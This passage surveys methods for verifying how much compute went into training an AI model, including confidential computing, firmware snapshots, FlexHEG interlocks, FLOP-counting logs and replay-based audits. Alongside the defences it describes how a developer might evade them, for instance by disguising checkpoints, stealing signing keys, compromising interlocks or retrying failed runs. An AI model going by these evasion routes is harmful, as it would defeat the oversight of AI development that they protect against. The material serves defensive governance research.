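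The largest advance is a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera processors. NVIDIA says its confidential computing now covers the full rack and that the platform's chips are in full production. StorageReview calls it the first platform with rack-wide confidential computing, with encryption on every connection between the chips. The 980 GB checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model, too large for PAL\*M's single GPU, would fit easily in one rack.

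However, a frontier training run needs many racks. A cluster of 8,192 GPUs would fill 114 of them, and NVIDIA claims protection only within each rack. Software would have to encrypt and authenticate the traffic between racks. The verifier would also need evidence that all 114 racks were working on the same job. The racks' recorders could provide it by checking one another's attestations and putting a shared job number in every record. This looks more like an engineering task than a research problem, but neither Atlas nor PAL\*M has demonstrated it.

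Using existing products also means relying on their makers. In its normal mode, Intel's joint attestation issues no token if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. Customers can check the GPU's evidence locally instead, but they still need NVIDIA to supply the reference measurements and confirm that the certificates remain valid. A domestic regulator could probably accept this, but a state that distrusts the United States might not want an American company to be able to halt its attestations.

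An operator that trains on another company's accelerators needs equivalent support from that company. The industry standard TDISP defines how a confidential virtual machine can take control of an attached device and trust it. In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) expected processors and devices with this feature to be available within a couple of years. TDISP covers the connection, but each vendor still has to build attestation into its chips and publish reference measurements for them.

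### Graphcore's design without a virtual machine

Vaswani and colleagues took a different approach with IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), an experimental addition to an accelerator from the British company Graphcore. A security chip on the accelerator's board manages the keys and signs the attestation. Code and data stay encrypted outside the accelerator. Graphcore's compiler fixes every calculation and data transfer before the job starts, so the host only passes encrypted data to and from the accelerator. On a GPU, the driver and other host software direct the job as it runs, so NVIDIA's design requires the verifier to trust an entire virtual machine, including its operating system.

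ITX also has its own way of linking jobs. Its attestation includes a counter that shows whether a job is starting fresh or resuming, and from which checkpoint. The accelerator encrypts each run's checkpoints under a key derived from secrets that the participants supply, and a later run can recover that key only if they all agree to resume. A checkpoint from another job would fail to decrypt.

This is a strong link within one declared job, but it doesn't solve the problem of split runs. The model's developer supplies the initial weights for each new job, and if those weights came from an earlier training run, the counter would still show a fresh start. A verifier would also need a hash of the initial weights, and one of the optimizer state, since the paper describes checkpoints as containing the model's weights.

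The prototype ran on one accelerator, and its designers had not yet implemented secure resumption. Training their largest image classifier took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, an increase of 3%. For the smallest model the increase was 58%, nearly all of it from setup that happens once per job. The security features took up less than 1% of the chip. ITX suggests that an accelerator can protect a training job with little overhead and without trusting the host, but only if its manufacturer designs it to do so.

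### Who approves the code

The larger trusted boundary matters because the operator's training code normally runs in the same virtual machine as the recorder. If that code has administrator rights, it could give the recorder one set of weights while training another. Attestation would correctly identify the whole software image, but the verifier would still need to know that the software recorded the weights actually being trained.

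One answer is to have someone inspect the code. In Laminator, the verifier keeps a list of approved enclave measurements and the claims that each enclave may make. An independent auditor could approve the measurements, so that the regulator never saw the developer's code. In ITX, every participant reviews the training script, compiles it separately and confirms that the results match. Both methods suit a program that rarely changes, but frontier developers revise their training code constantly, and each revision would produce a new measurement that someone would have to approve.

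Petrie and Aarne suggest giving developers a programming interface that blocks rule-breaking jobs. For checkpoints, a small approved layer would handle all loading, hashing and saving, and the developer's code would run above it with fewer privileges. The verifier would inspect only the lower layer, and the developer could change the rest freely. This seems the most practical arrangement, although it requires a dependable barrier between the two layers inside the virtual machine and wouldn't stop a developer from disguising weights as training data.

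### What if the operator runs other software?

Attested software can't prevent an operator from restarting the same GPUs with an ordinary system and training a model without recording it. Petrie and Aarne concede that recording in software can show how someone used the hardware but can't prevent forbidden uses.

A rule against recognizing unattested work can deal with much of the problem. The operator would have to show that a model was below the compute threshold, and could do so only with a complete chain. The operator couldn't fill a gap in the chain afterward, because an honest recorder signs only for jobs it has observed. Continuing the training in an attested job wouldn't hide the gap either, because the recorder would hash the starting weights and find no record of a parent checkpoint.

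The rule could also cover unrecorded time. If a regulator assumed that every GPU spent its unrecorded hours training at peak speed, a cluster of 8,192 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 14 days without records. An operator who wanted to stay below the threshold would then have a strong reason to keep the recorder on. This would burden honest operators, who also use their GPUs to answer users' questions and would have to attest that work too or have the regulator count it as training.

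Recording inside confidential virtual machines works when the operator wants something from the verifier, such as permission to sell a model in the European Union. It does little about a company that uses a model only internally and has GPUs that the verifier doesn't know about. Petrie and Aarne judge that attested software may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. For international agreements, they see it as a way to start verifying while more trustworthy hardware is developed.

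They also describe a stronger form of refusal. Modified firmware could make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new license, which the operator would get only after auditors had received satisfactory records. An operator who ran unattested software would soon have no working chips. But only the manufacturer can sign such firmware, so this version gives up one of the main attractions of the software approach, that it can use the hardware as sold.

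## The case for recording in chip firmware or an added processor

An operator can avoid a recorder in a virtual machine by restarting the server with a different system. A recorder in firmware, the low-level code that runs on a device's own components, is harder to avoid. A chip with secure boot starts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so it keeps recording even if the operator replaces the operating system and the training script. A recorder on an added processor between the accelerator and the rest of the data center could be even harder to avoid, because checkpoints would have to pass through it.

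A recorder at this level would also cover models that the operator never plans to sell or declare. Baker and colleagues compare six approaches to verification and expect features built into the chip to eventually leave the smallest margin of error. These features require changes to the firmware or hardware, and the manufacturer usually has to help.

### Random snapshots of memory

In a large training job, each accelerator keeps a shard of the weights in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and updates it at every step. Shavit proposes that firmware record this shard from time to time:

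1. At each clock cycle, with a very small probability, the firmware raises an interrupt that briefly freezes the chip.
2. The chip sends a copy of its shard to the host, and the operator keeps the copy in its own storage.
3. The firmware hashes the shard.
4. The firmware writes the hash to permanent memory that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.
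5. Later, the verifier picks a hash and asks for the shard behind it.

Each chip can take snapshots rarely, and Shavit assumes an average of one every ten days. On the 8,192 chips of the earlier example, that comes to about 819 a day and 19,700 over a 24-day job. About 9% of the chips would take no snapshot in that time, but the job as a whole could not avoid them. Snapshots slow the job mainly by making chips wait, since the chips work in step and one frozen chip can hold up the rest. If each pause lasted a second, the job would lose about 14 minutes a day, or 1%.

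The verifier cannot learn the job's history from the hash of one shard. The operator has to supply a history that leads to the shard, and the verifier has to test that history by repeating parts of the training.

### Snapshots or records at load and save?

Random snapshots can catch states that nobody declared. Suppose an operator disguises trained weights as a data file, loads the file and then unpacks the weights into position. A recorder that covers only declared loads and saves would hash the file as data and find no parent checkpoint. A snapshot taken days later would contain the unpacked weights, and the operator would have to explain where they came from. Snapshots could also expose an operator who swaps in false weights just before each save, because the true weights have to be in memory for the rest of the job.

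Records made when a checkpoint is loaded or saved show ancestry much better than snapshots do. A snapshot is usually taken between two saves, so its hash matches no checkpoint and doesn't identify a parent. Snapshots also give only a rough estimate of a job's size. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a job that produced 1,000 snapshots took about 10,000 chip-days.

The same firmware could record loads and saves and also take snapshots. The load-and-save records would establish the chain of checkpoints, and the operator would have to name the two checkpoints each snapshot fell between. Since the operator doesn't choose when snapshots happen, any stretch of the chain might be checked. Shavit also suggests having the firmware log a hash of the planned training data and settings at the start of the job, so that the operator can't invent a history to fit a snapshot afterward. Logging this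 hash in advance is difficult for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to link the states in between. Its protocol ties the model's parameters to a "certificate tape" during training, using a geometric sketch of the parameters that is fast to compute and takes little memory. If θ stands for the parameters, s for the rest of the training state, d for the data and f for the training rule, a step is valid when

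(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Replacing the weights halfway through a job would break this rule. The security argument is that an operator would need many invalid steps to break the tape's continuity, so a verifier who checks steps at random has a good chance of finding one.

### How firmware could find the weights

An accelerator receives a checkpoint as bytes in memory rather than as a file. Those bytes sit beside training data, gradients and temporary results, and each training program arranges this memory differently. If all 80 GB of an H100's memory were hashed to avoid having to identify the weights, the hash would also cover the temporary results and would match no saved checkpoint.

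Shavit describes two ways to locate the weights. The firmware could log the regions that the operator says contain weights, along with a copy of the compiled code running on the chip. A verifier would later match this code to its source and work out where the weights must have been. Alternatively, the firmware could refuse to run code until a server that the verifier trusts has checked and signed it, as Apple does for iPhone apps. With the first method, developers can revise their code freely, but the verifier learns of a false location only afterward. The second method establishes the location before the job starts, but every code revision needs approval, as with confidential virtual machines.

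The workload certificates of Baker and colleagues are reliable only if the operator correctly declares where the model and data sit in memory. Baker and colleagues list checking that declaration among their unsolved problems. Even if trustworthy system software can read the chip's memory and see the programs it runs, a verifier still needs a way to confirm the code and the locations when the operator is trying to disguise them.

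Petrie and Aarne suggest one kind of check. The developer declares each operation as the accelerator performs it, for example that it multiplied matrix A by matrix B and wrote the result to C. A separate trusted processor then recalculates a random sample of the results. To check the entry in row i and column j of C, it needs only row i of A and column j of B:

Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Bₖⱼ

If the operator declares that B holds the weights but multiplies by other weights stored elsewhere, almost every entry of C will be wrong for the declared B, and a single check will probably expose the lie. Detecting smaller deceptions takes more checks. If 1% of the entries are false, the probability that 500 random checks miss all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. These checks cover only the declared operations, so the verifier would also need to know that the accelerator performed no others. Petrie and Aarne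 warn that badly timed checks or hidden state inside the accelerator could leave gaps.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator's declarations take up 10 KB per second, which comes to about 170 TB for 8,192 chips over 24 days. They therefore suggest that the trusted processors summarize the log during the run, perhaps each time the job saves its weights.

Accelerators also run climate models and other simulations, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to tell these apart from training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt a share of the chips from the system, and the verifier's conclusions would apply only to the rest.

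### A processor on the data path

Petrie and Aarne's proposal belongs to a larger design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. FlexHEG adds to an accelerator a "guarantee processor" that observes the work and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's main data path, a position they call an interlock. All data and instructions entering the accelerator pass through it, and it can stop any that break the rules.

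This position lets the verifier treat the accelerator as a black box. The interlock monitors the accelerator's inputs and outputs whether or not the accelerator's own reports are accurate. It can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it. The guarantee processors exchange the encryption keys, and in doing so identify the devices that make up the cluster.

Designers could put the guarantee processor in several places:

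| Location | What it could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small processors already on the GPU | The whole chip, including its memory controllers | The design is secret and only the chipmaker can sign new firmware |
| The HBM | Weights, gradients and other data in memory | Current HBM has little or no programmable computing ability |
| The network card | Traffic between servers, and memory through direct reads | Cloud companies have their own networking systems, which would be costly to replace |
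| The server's management module | Power use, and possibly memory | It is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising choice for anyone other than the chipmaker. It already handles large amounts of traffic, and data centers can swap in a card from another manufacturer.

But a network card can't record data that doesn't pass through it. GPUs in a rack such as NVIDIA's NVL72 exchange data over NVLink instead, and an operator could load a checkpoint from a drive inside the server. The card could cover these gaps by reading the accelerator's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne note that a sophisticated operator might be able to fake these reads. NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocked such reads in April 2025. A processor on the GPU avoids these problems, but the verifier then depends on the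 chipmaker again.

The closer the interlock sits to the accelerator, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne compare the cost of encrypting traffic at three points on an H100:

| Connection | Data rate | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, toward the host and network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| NVLink, between GPUs | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| HBM, between the processor and its memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

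As a rough guide, they think developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs would therefore be reasonable under regulation, while encrypting all memory traffic would need high-level political support.

### Receipts and operation counts

Petrie and colleagues describe how FlexHEG devices could trace a model's compute without relying on how the operator divides the work into jobs. Whenever an accelerator sends out a result, its guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt recording how much computation went into it. The result might be a shard of weights, a gradient or an activation (an intermediate value that one part of the model passes to the next). A verifier can find the model's total compute by following the receipts back to the random starting weights.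 The devices can also add up the compute themselves and reveal only that the total is below a certain amount.

The difficulty is that accelerators in a training job constantly exchange results, so the same work would appear in many receipts. Petrie and Aarne's "Multi-Accelerator FLOP Counting" algorithm deals with this by keeping a separate count for every accelerator:

1. At the start, the operator switches every accelerator off and on again, so that its memory retains nothing from earlier work.
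2. Each interlock gives itself a new session ID and sets that session's operation count to zero. The count then rises as the accelerator works.
3. When an accelerator sends data, its interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every session that could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
4. When data arrives, the receiving interlock merges the two logs. It adds any sessions missing from its own log, and where both logs list a session, it keeps the higher count.

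In symbols, if accelerator a receives data from accelerator b, then for every session s

L_a(s) ← max(L_a(s), L_b(s))

and the total behind a's data is the sum of all the counts in L_a. Taking the higher count works because a session's count never falls, so the higher count already includes the lower one.

The first three rows below follow Petrie and Aarne's own example, and the fourth takes it one step further:

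| Event | A's log | B's log | Total from the log | Total from a single running tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| A performs 500 more and sends the result to B | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | 3,500 | 8,500 |

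With a single tally, A adds B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and so counts its first 2,000 operations twice. In a real job, accelerators share gradients at each step, so two that kept single tallies would roughly double their totals each time.

Each log entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for 8,192 accelerators would be about 230 KB. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 30 MB for a million accelerators, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. During a long transmission, the accelerator may keep computing after its interlock has sent the log. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for further operations in advance and halts the transmission if the accelerator exceeds it.

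Switching the accelerators off between jobs empties their logs, so the algorithm cannot follow a split training run by itself. In Petrie and Aarne's design, data can leave the system with a signed certificate containing the full log. If the certificate also included the checkpoint's hash, the next job's interlocks could confirm that they had loaded the same checkpoint and merge the old log into the new one. The interlocks would then keep the count within each job, and the hash chain would connect it across jobs.

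Data without a certificate could be a disguised old checkpoint. The interlock records the data's hash and size and marks its source as unknown. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect the data to confirm, for example, that people wrote it, or that the rules could require proof that the data had existed for some time, such as an old entry containing its hash on a public blockchain. They calculate that if the system stopped every job at 10^26 operations and accepted only data at least three months old, an operator would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting from disguised checkpoints. The three-month wait would also apply to honest developers who wanted to train on recent data.

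The algorithm counts everything that could have influenced a result, which isn't quite what the law counts. If an accelerator ran an unrelated job earlier in the same session, the algorithm would count that job's operations too, so operators would have to restart their chips between jobs. The algorithm can also miss work that the law counts. An accelerator that generates synthetic data and discards all of it sends nothing, so its work never enters another accelerator's log, but the European Commission counts discarded samples if the synthetic data isn't public.

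The count also depends on every interlock passing on an accurate log. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator could train one model on two supposedly separate clusters by compromising only a few devices and using them to carry averaged gradients between the clusters. In a FlexHEG system, a compromised interlock could remove the log from the data it forwards, and the second cluster's count would then omit the first cluster's operations.

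### Whose help does it need?

Putting a recorder in firmware depends mainly on the chipmaker, which has to write the logging code or let others write it, then sign it and stop signing versions that don't log. Shavit adds that chips need rollback protection, so that an operator can't reinstall an older signed version, and that they may have to prove by a certain date that they have updated. He cites as a precedent NVIDIA's use of firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

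A verifier may distrust even a cooperative chipmaker, and firmware on a secret chip design is hard for outsiders to audit. A guarantee processor could be small and slow enough that its full design could be published without revealing trade secrets. Inspectors could then compare randomly chosen chips with the published design, although how to do so is still an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. Updates could require signatures from several governments, so that no single government could switch off the recording or add its own restrictions.

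For a rival state, the best argument for a separate processor is that the verifier would have to trust only one simple, open component and its enclosure, not an entire GPU and the company that designed it. A domestic regulator has less reason to wait for such a processor, because firmware from a chipmaker that is already subject to the courts may be good enough.

### How long would it take?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips would displace the old ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after chipmakers began building security hardware into accelerators. If chipmakers began in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne were aiming for large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies were planning to build so many data centers between 2025 and 2030.

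Updating firmware or replacing network cards would be faster. Petrie and Aarne think this could reach data centers within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate with existing hardware. They outline a research program that they estimate would cost $10 million to $100 million, including 10 to 40 person-years to design an open guarantee processor and about 24 to build the system for declaring and checking operations. Nobody had finished this work. The FlexHEG prototype they mention measures an accelerator's power use, which is much simpler than handling all of its data.

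A separate device outside the servers might be ready even sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes one that fingerprints the data entering and leaving a cluster, and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months with fairly cheap parts. Such a device could hash checkpoints on their way to and from outside storage without changing the accelerators, but it would miss any checkpoint that stayed on a drive inside the cluster.

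In April 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms as "currently deployable," "near-term," "requires R&D" or "speculative." Counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, and FlexHEG's verifiable claims were all rated "requires R&D," meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. For metering on the chip, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. The total of 5.5 to 8 years is close to Petrie and Aarne's range.

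Ansari gives the same rating to attesting workloads through confidential computing, partly because GPUs did not yet support confidential computing for multi-GPU jobs. NVIDIA now offers this protection for a full rack, so that objection no longer applies, and the software approach is further ahead than in Ansari's ratings.

Ansari also compares three designs for an operation meter. The cheapest would adapt the H100's existing performance counters, which already track floating-point operations and memory accesses. Engineers built these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who tries to cheat. The second design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari doubts that blocks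 this small have enough room for defenses against physical attack. The third design, FlexHEG's single guarantee processor, is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the accelerator. Ansari therefore recommends the existing counters for cooperative companies under domestic regulation, and an enclosed guarantee processor for treaties.

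### Could cryptography replace the extra hardware?

Some researchers want to avoid special hardware. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) says that a method of certifying training should prove that the developer carried out the training procedure it had committed to, and should support claims about the compute used, the type of training and the filtering of the data. The method should also keep the developer's secrets and add less than 10% to the cost of training.

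Peigné and colleagues argue that dedicated hardware faces structural obstacles, whether it is an attested accelerator, a processor that monitors memory, or a modified network card. They instead propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data. Shavit ruled out such proofs for large training runs in 2023 because they were too inefficient. Earlier systems could only handle running finished models or light fine-tuning, for models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

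A proof of this kind could remove the verifier's need to trust the chip for runs that the operator declares. It would not reveal a run that the operator kept secret, but firmware on the chips would still take snapshots of that run.

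## The case for recomputing training instead of trusting the chip

A load-and-save record contains the hashes of a job's starting and ending checkpoints and the amount of compute the job used. This is enough if the recorder is genuine, but the record is worthless if the operator has obtained the recorder's signing key, because the operator can then pair any two checkpoints. The operator could use 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model in a hidden run, then sign a false record that training it from random weights took only 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Both hashes would match real files, but they wouldn't show that the declared training produced the second checkpoint from the first.

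The operator also has physical access to the chip. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, point out that clients of attested hardware lose all their guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. Rival states also have reason to distrust the manufacturer. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites researchers who hid a backdoor in a chip by changing only the chemical doping of its transistors, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

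The alternative is to check the training itself by repeating its steps. Each step turns one training state into the next. Anyone who has the state before a step, the batch of data and the training code can repeat the step on another machine and compare the results. A false result would fail this comparison even if it had been signed with a stolen key. Repeating steps also tests the compute figure, which is calculated from the size of the model and the number of tokens it processed.

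### Proof-of-learning

The idea of verifying a training run by replaying parts of it goes back to Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check work a developer had farmed out to strangers' computers. During training, the developer saves the model's state at intervals and records the data used in each step. A verifier later picks some pairs of neighboring states, repeats the training from the first state in each pair, and compares the result with the second.

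The outcome rarely matches exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The verifier therefore accepts a segment if the recomputed weights W′ are close enough to the claimed weights W:

distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

Jia and colleagues argue that someone who has only the finished weights would have to forge such a history by running the training algorithm backward to a plausible start. Their analysis finds that this takes at least as much work as running it forward.

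That argument concerns a thief who wants credit for training it didn't do. An operator hiding a split run did the training but wants to declare less of it. It could exploit the tolerance δ by nudging the weights in every segment by slightly less than δ toward a model it had trained elsewhere, and each comparison would still pass.

Later work found that proof-of-learning could be spoofed. According to Srivastava and colleagues, protocols that compare weights in this way are open to forgery because differences between machines introduce errors.

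### Removing the tolerance

Srivastava and colleagues tried to make two different GPUs produce exactly the same weights. This is hard because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Adding 10.02, 13.1628 and 0.2 with 16-bit rounding can give 23.391 or 23.375, depending on the order. Different GPU models divide large sums among their circuits in different ways, and over thousands of training steps the tiny rounding differences lead to different weights.

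One fix is to calculate in a more precise format than the model needs, then round after every layer. This removes most differences between GPUs, which are in the last few digits. But sometimes a value is almost exactly halfway between two allowed numbers, and one GPU rounds up while the other rounds down. Srivastava and colleagues have the developer log the rounding direction for values near the halfway point. An auditor repeating the run copies those decisions and ignores the log everywhere else.

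The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on three NVIDIA GPU models. The weights were identical for every pairing of developer and auditor. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but the developer couldn't tell in advance which ones, so it had to log far more. The compressed log for GPT-2 took about 20 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB for saving the weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

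Once the weights match exactly, hashes can replace the tolerance. The developer and the auditor each hash their weights at the same intervals and build a Merkle tree over the run. If the roots match, the audit is over. If they don't, the two parties compare the hashes for the first half of the run. If those differ, the first disagreement is in that half; otherwise it is in the second. They then repeat the search within the half that contains it. With 1,024 saved states, ten rounds locate the first state on which the parties disagree. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that state and the previous one, which both parties accept. A developer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

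This scheme is "optimistic" because nobody repeats anything unless someone raises a challenge. It needs only one honest auditor, but that auditor has to repeat the entire run. For each of the three jobs in the split-run example, that would take another 8,192 H100s for 24 days. The binary search reduces only the judge's work. Few regulators have such a cluster, and Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines to future work.

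### Replaying steps while the job runs

*Training Witnesses* avoids a second full run by replaying a small random share of the steps during training. Its designers want researchers to be able to trust one another's results, but the method suits compute verification as well. For every step, a recording program does the following:

1. It takes fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
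2. It lets the step run, then takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It hashes the record so far and uses the result to draw a random number. In the published tests, this selected one step in a hundred for replay. Because the draw depends on fingerprints already in the record, the operator can't decide to cheat only on steps that will escape a check.
4. If the draw selects the step, the program repeats it using a sealed copy of the compiled training code. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and the exact value of one randomly chosen weight.
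5. It signs the record and adds it to the chain.

Hashing every weight at every step would be slow, so the program first shrinks each weight matrix θ to a sketch:

r = θQ

Q has far fewer columns than θ, and its columns are fixed random directions at right angles to each other. The program hashes r instead of θ. Some changes to the weights leave r unchanged, but if Q has l columns, any such change must alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. The more weights such a change alters, the more likely the exact comparison of a random weight will expose it.

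The program fingerprints the optimizer state differently, using fresh random multipliers that it then discards. Each round misses a difference with probability at most one half, so 20 rounds would miss it less than once in a million times.

Each entry in the signed chain contains the previous entry's hash and the public key for the next signature. The program uses each signing key once, then derives the next one from it with a one-way function. An operator who stole the current key could forge later entries but couldn't re-sign earlier ones.

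The largest model in the tests had 2.02 billion parameters and ran on two H100s. With 1% of steps replayed, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more GPU memory. The system almost always detected swapped, added and removed training data at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

The closest earlier method is in Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia's *Probabilistic audits for verifiable training and outcome improvement in decentralized learning*, also from 2026. *Training Witnesses* says this method also relies on committing first and checking at random, but saves and replays full checkpoints, which requires more resources from both the developer and the verifier. On a model with 100 million parameters, the version with sketches ran much faster than a baseline that copied out the full state at every step.

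In *Training Witnesses*, the operator's own machine runs the replay, controlled by a program that the verifier has to trust. The designers obfuscate this program and hide its keys inside it, and they assume that the operator can't imitate it, extract its code or modify it undetected. The program also shares a Python session with the operator's training script, and the designers call their protection of that session "best-effort." They had an AI agent, Kimi K3, attack the system for eight hours without success, but didn't commission a professional security audit.

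This version replaces trust in the chip with trust in a recording program that the operator holds, and an intelligence service could study that program for years. That seems a poor trade for a treaty, but the stakes are much lower for academic leaderboards, which this version was intended for. The designers also describe a stricter version in which a cryptographic proof would guarantee that the recording program ran correctly, but their fast implementation doesn't use it.

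### How many steps does a verifier need to replay?

Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of replay, and replaying a false step always exposes it. The probability that k false steps all escape is 0.99^k. For 300 false steps,

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The length of the run makes no difference. If the job of 20 trillion tokens in the earlier example used 16 million tokens per step, it would have 1.25 million steps, and those 300 would be only 0.024% of them. Replaying 1% of the job means repeating 12,500 steps, about six hours' work for the original cluster.

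With a fixed number of replays, the chance of catching a false step depends on what share of the steps are false. Cankaya calculates that 300 random checks have a 95.1% chance of finding a flaw if 1% of the items are flawed. In the same job, 1% would be 12,500 false steps. If only 300 steps were false, 300 random checks would have a 7% chance of finding one.

An operator who wants to hide a parent checkpoint needs only one false step. The job starts from random weights, and at some point the operator replaces them with another model's trained weights and claims that an ordinary training step produced them. A verifier who replays a random 1% of steps will miss this swap 99% of the time, so random replay alone is a weak defense against the fraud that checkpoint chains are meant to prevent.

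As a simple improvement, the program could always replay the steps in which the weights changed most, in addition to random ones. Ordinary training changes the weights a little at a time, so a sudden switch to another model would stand out. To hide the switch, the operator would have to spread it over hundreds of steps, which would give random replay hundreds of chances to catch it.

The 5% figure also assumes that a replay never misses a false step. The formal guarantee in *Training Witnesses* is weaker if an attacker changes as few weights as possible in ways the sketch doesn't detect. Suppose the sketch keeps 1% of each matrix's columns and the attacker changes a weight in every row. The guaranteed chance that a replay exposes the change is then only about 1%, which is the chance that the exact comparison includes an altered weight. On that bound, 300 false steps would escape detection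 with a probability of about 97%, and that probability would fall to 5% only after about 30,000 false steps. This is a worst case, and the designers' attempts to evade the sketch by optimizing against it failed. The weaker guarantee matters more for small hidden backdoors than for split runs, since replacing one model with another changes nearly every weight.

An operator could also evade detection by retrying. With a 5% chance of escaping on each run, it would succeed after about 20 attempts on average if it could discard every run in which it was caught. In *Training Witnesses*, the recording program therefore generates a new random number for each run. The verifier allows only one attempt per number and treats an abandoned run as a failure. That rule suits short experiments, but large training jobs sometimes crash, so a verifier would need a way to let an honest operator resume.

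### Where rival states could replay training

Cankaya's design is for governments that don't trust each other's chips or software. The working paper comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The design separates collecting evidence from evaluating it, so the equipment in the data center can be very simple.

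Collection relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. A tap sits on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world and hashes everything that crosses it, without interpreting it. The verifier gets only the hashes, while the operator keeps the underlying data, or the means to reproduce it, and a list of what each stretch of traffic was.

The verifier can later choose some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The data goes to an isolated room inside the operator's facility, so it never leaves the site. The room contains three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three check the data against the hashes and repeat the declared computation. A result leaves the room only if their verdicts match.

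Nobody has to trust the same chip as anyone else:

| Part | Who relies on it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Verifier | The operator recalculates every hash and sees everything the taps send |
| Gateway for outgoing messages | Operator, to remove hidden signals | The verifier's device compares what it sent with what the gateway passed on |
| Small control computers in the isolated room | Each party relies on its own | Nothing leaves unless their results agree |
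| Fast accelerators that repeat the work | Nobody | The control computer never tells them which answer to expect |
| Fiber splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Both | Both can inspect them, since they contain no digital logic |

The auditors can use ordinary AI chips because they withhold the expected answer from the chips. A compromised chip could repeat the operator's claimed result if it had access to it, but otherwise it has to do the calculation to get the right answer.

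The amount of hardware needed for recomputation looks manageable. At the speed assumed for the original cluster, 72 H100s would need about three minutes to repeat one step of the 70-billion-parameter job. Repeating 300 steps would take 16 hours, and repeating 1% of the job would take almost four weeks.

Collecting the evidence is harder for training than for answering users' questions. A group of a few hundred accelerators can serve a model by itself, and the prompts and answers that cross its boundary are small. In a training run, thousands of accelerators constantly exchange gradients. Either the boundary has to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps have to monitor the internal networks that carry gradients and checkpoints. Cankaya expects that those taps would have to randomly sample the light in the fibers because there is too much data to hash. Engineers are still testing whether that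 is feasible.

Auditors also need the recomputation to match the original exactly, since small discrepancies could hide a message or a false step. Cankaya argues that if operators record the chip model, the software versions, the batch size and how the job was divided among chips, another machine could then reproduce the original order of additions and get an exact match. Cankaya demonstrated this for answers from a language model with 4 billion parameters.

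Peigné and colleagues report that forcing operations into a fixed order slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. When a job also splits individual layers across chips, as many large jobs do, the available settings for fixing the order reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné and colleagues propose custom software to avoid this loss.

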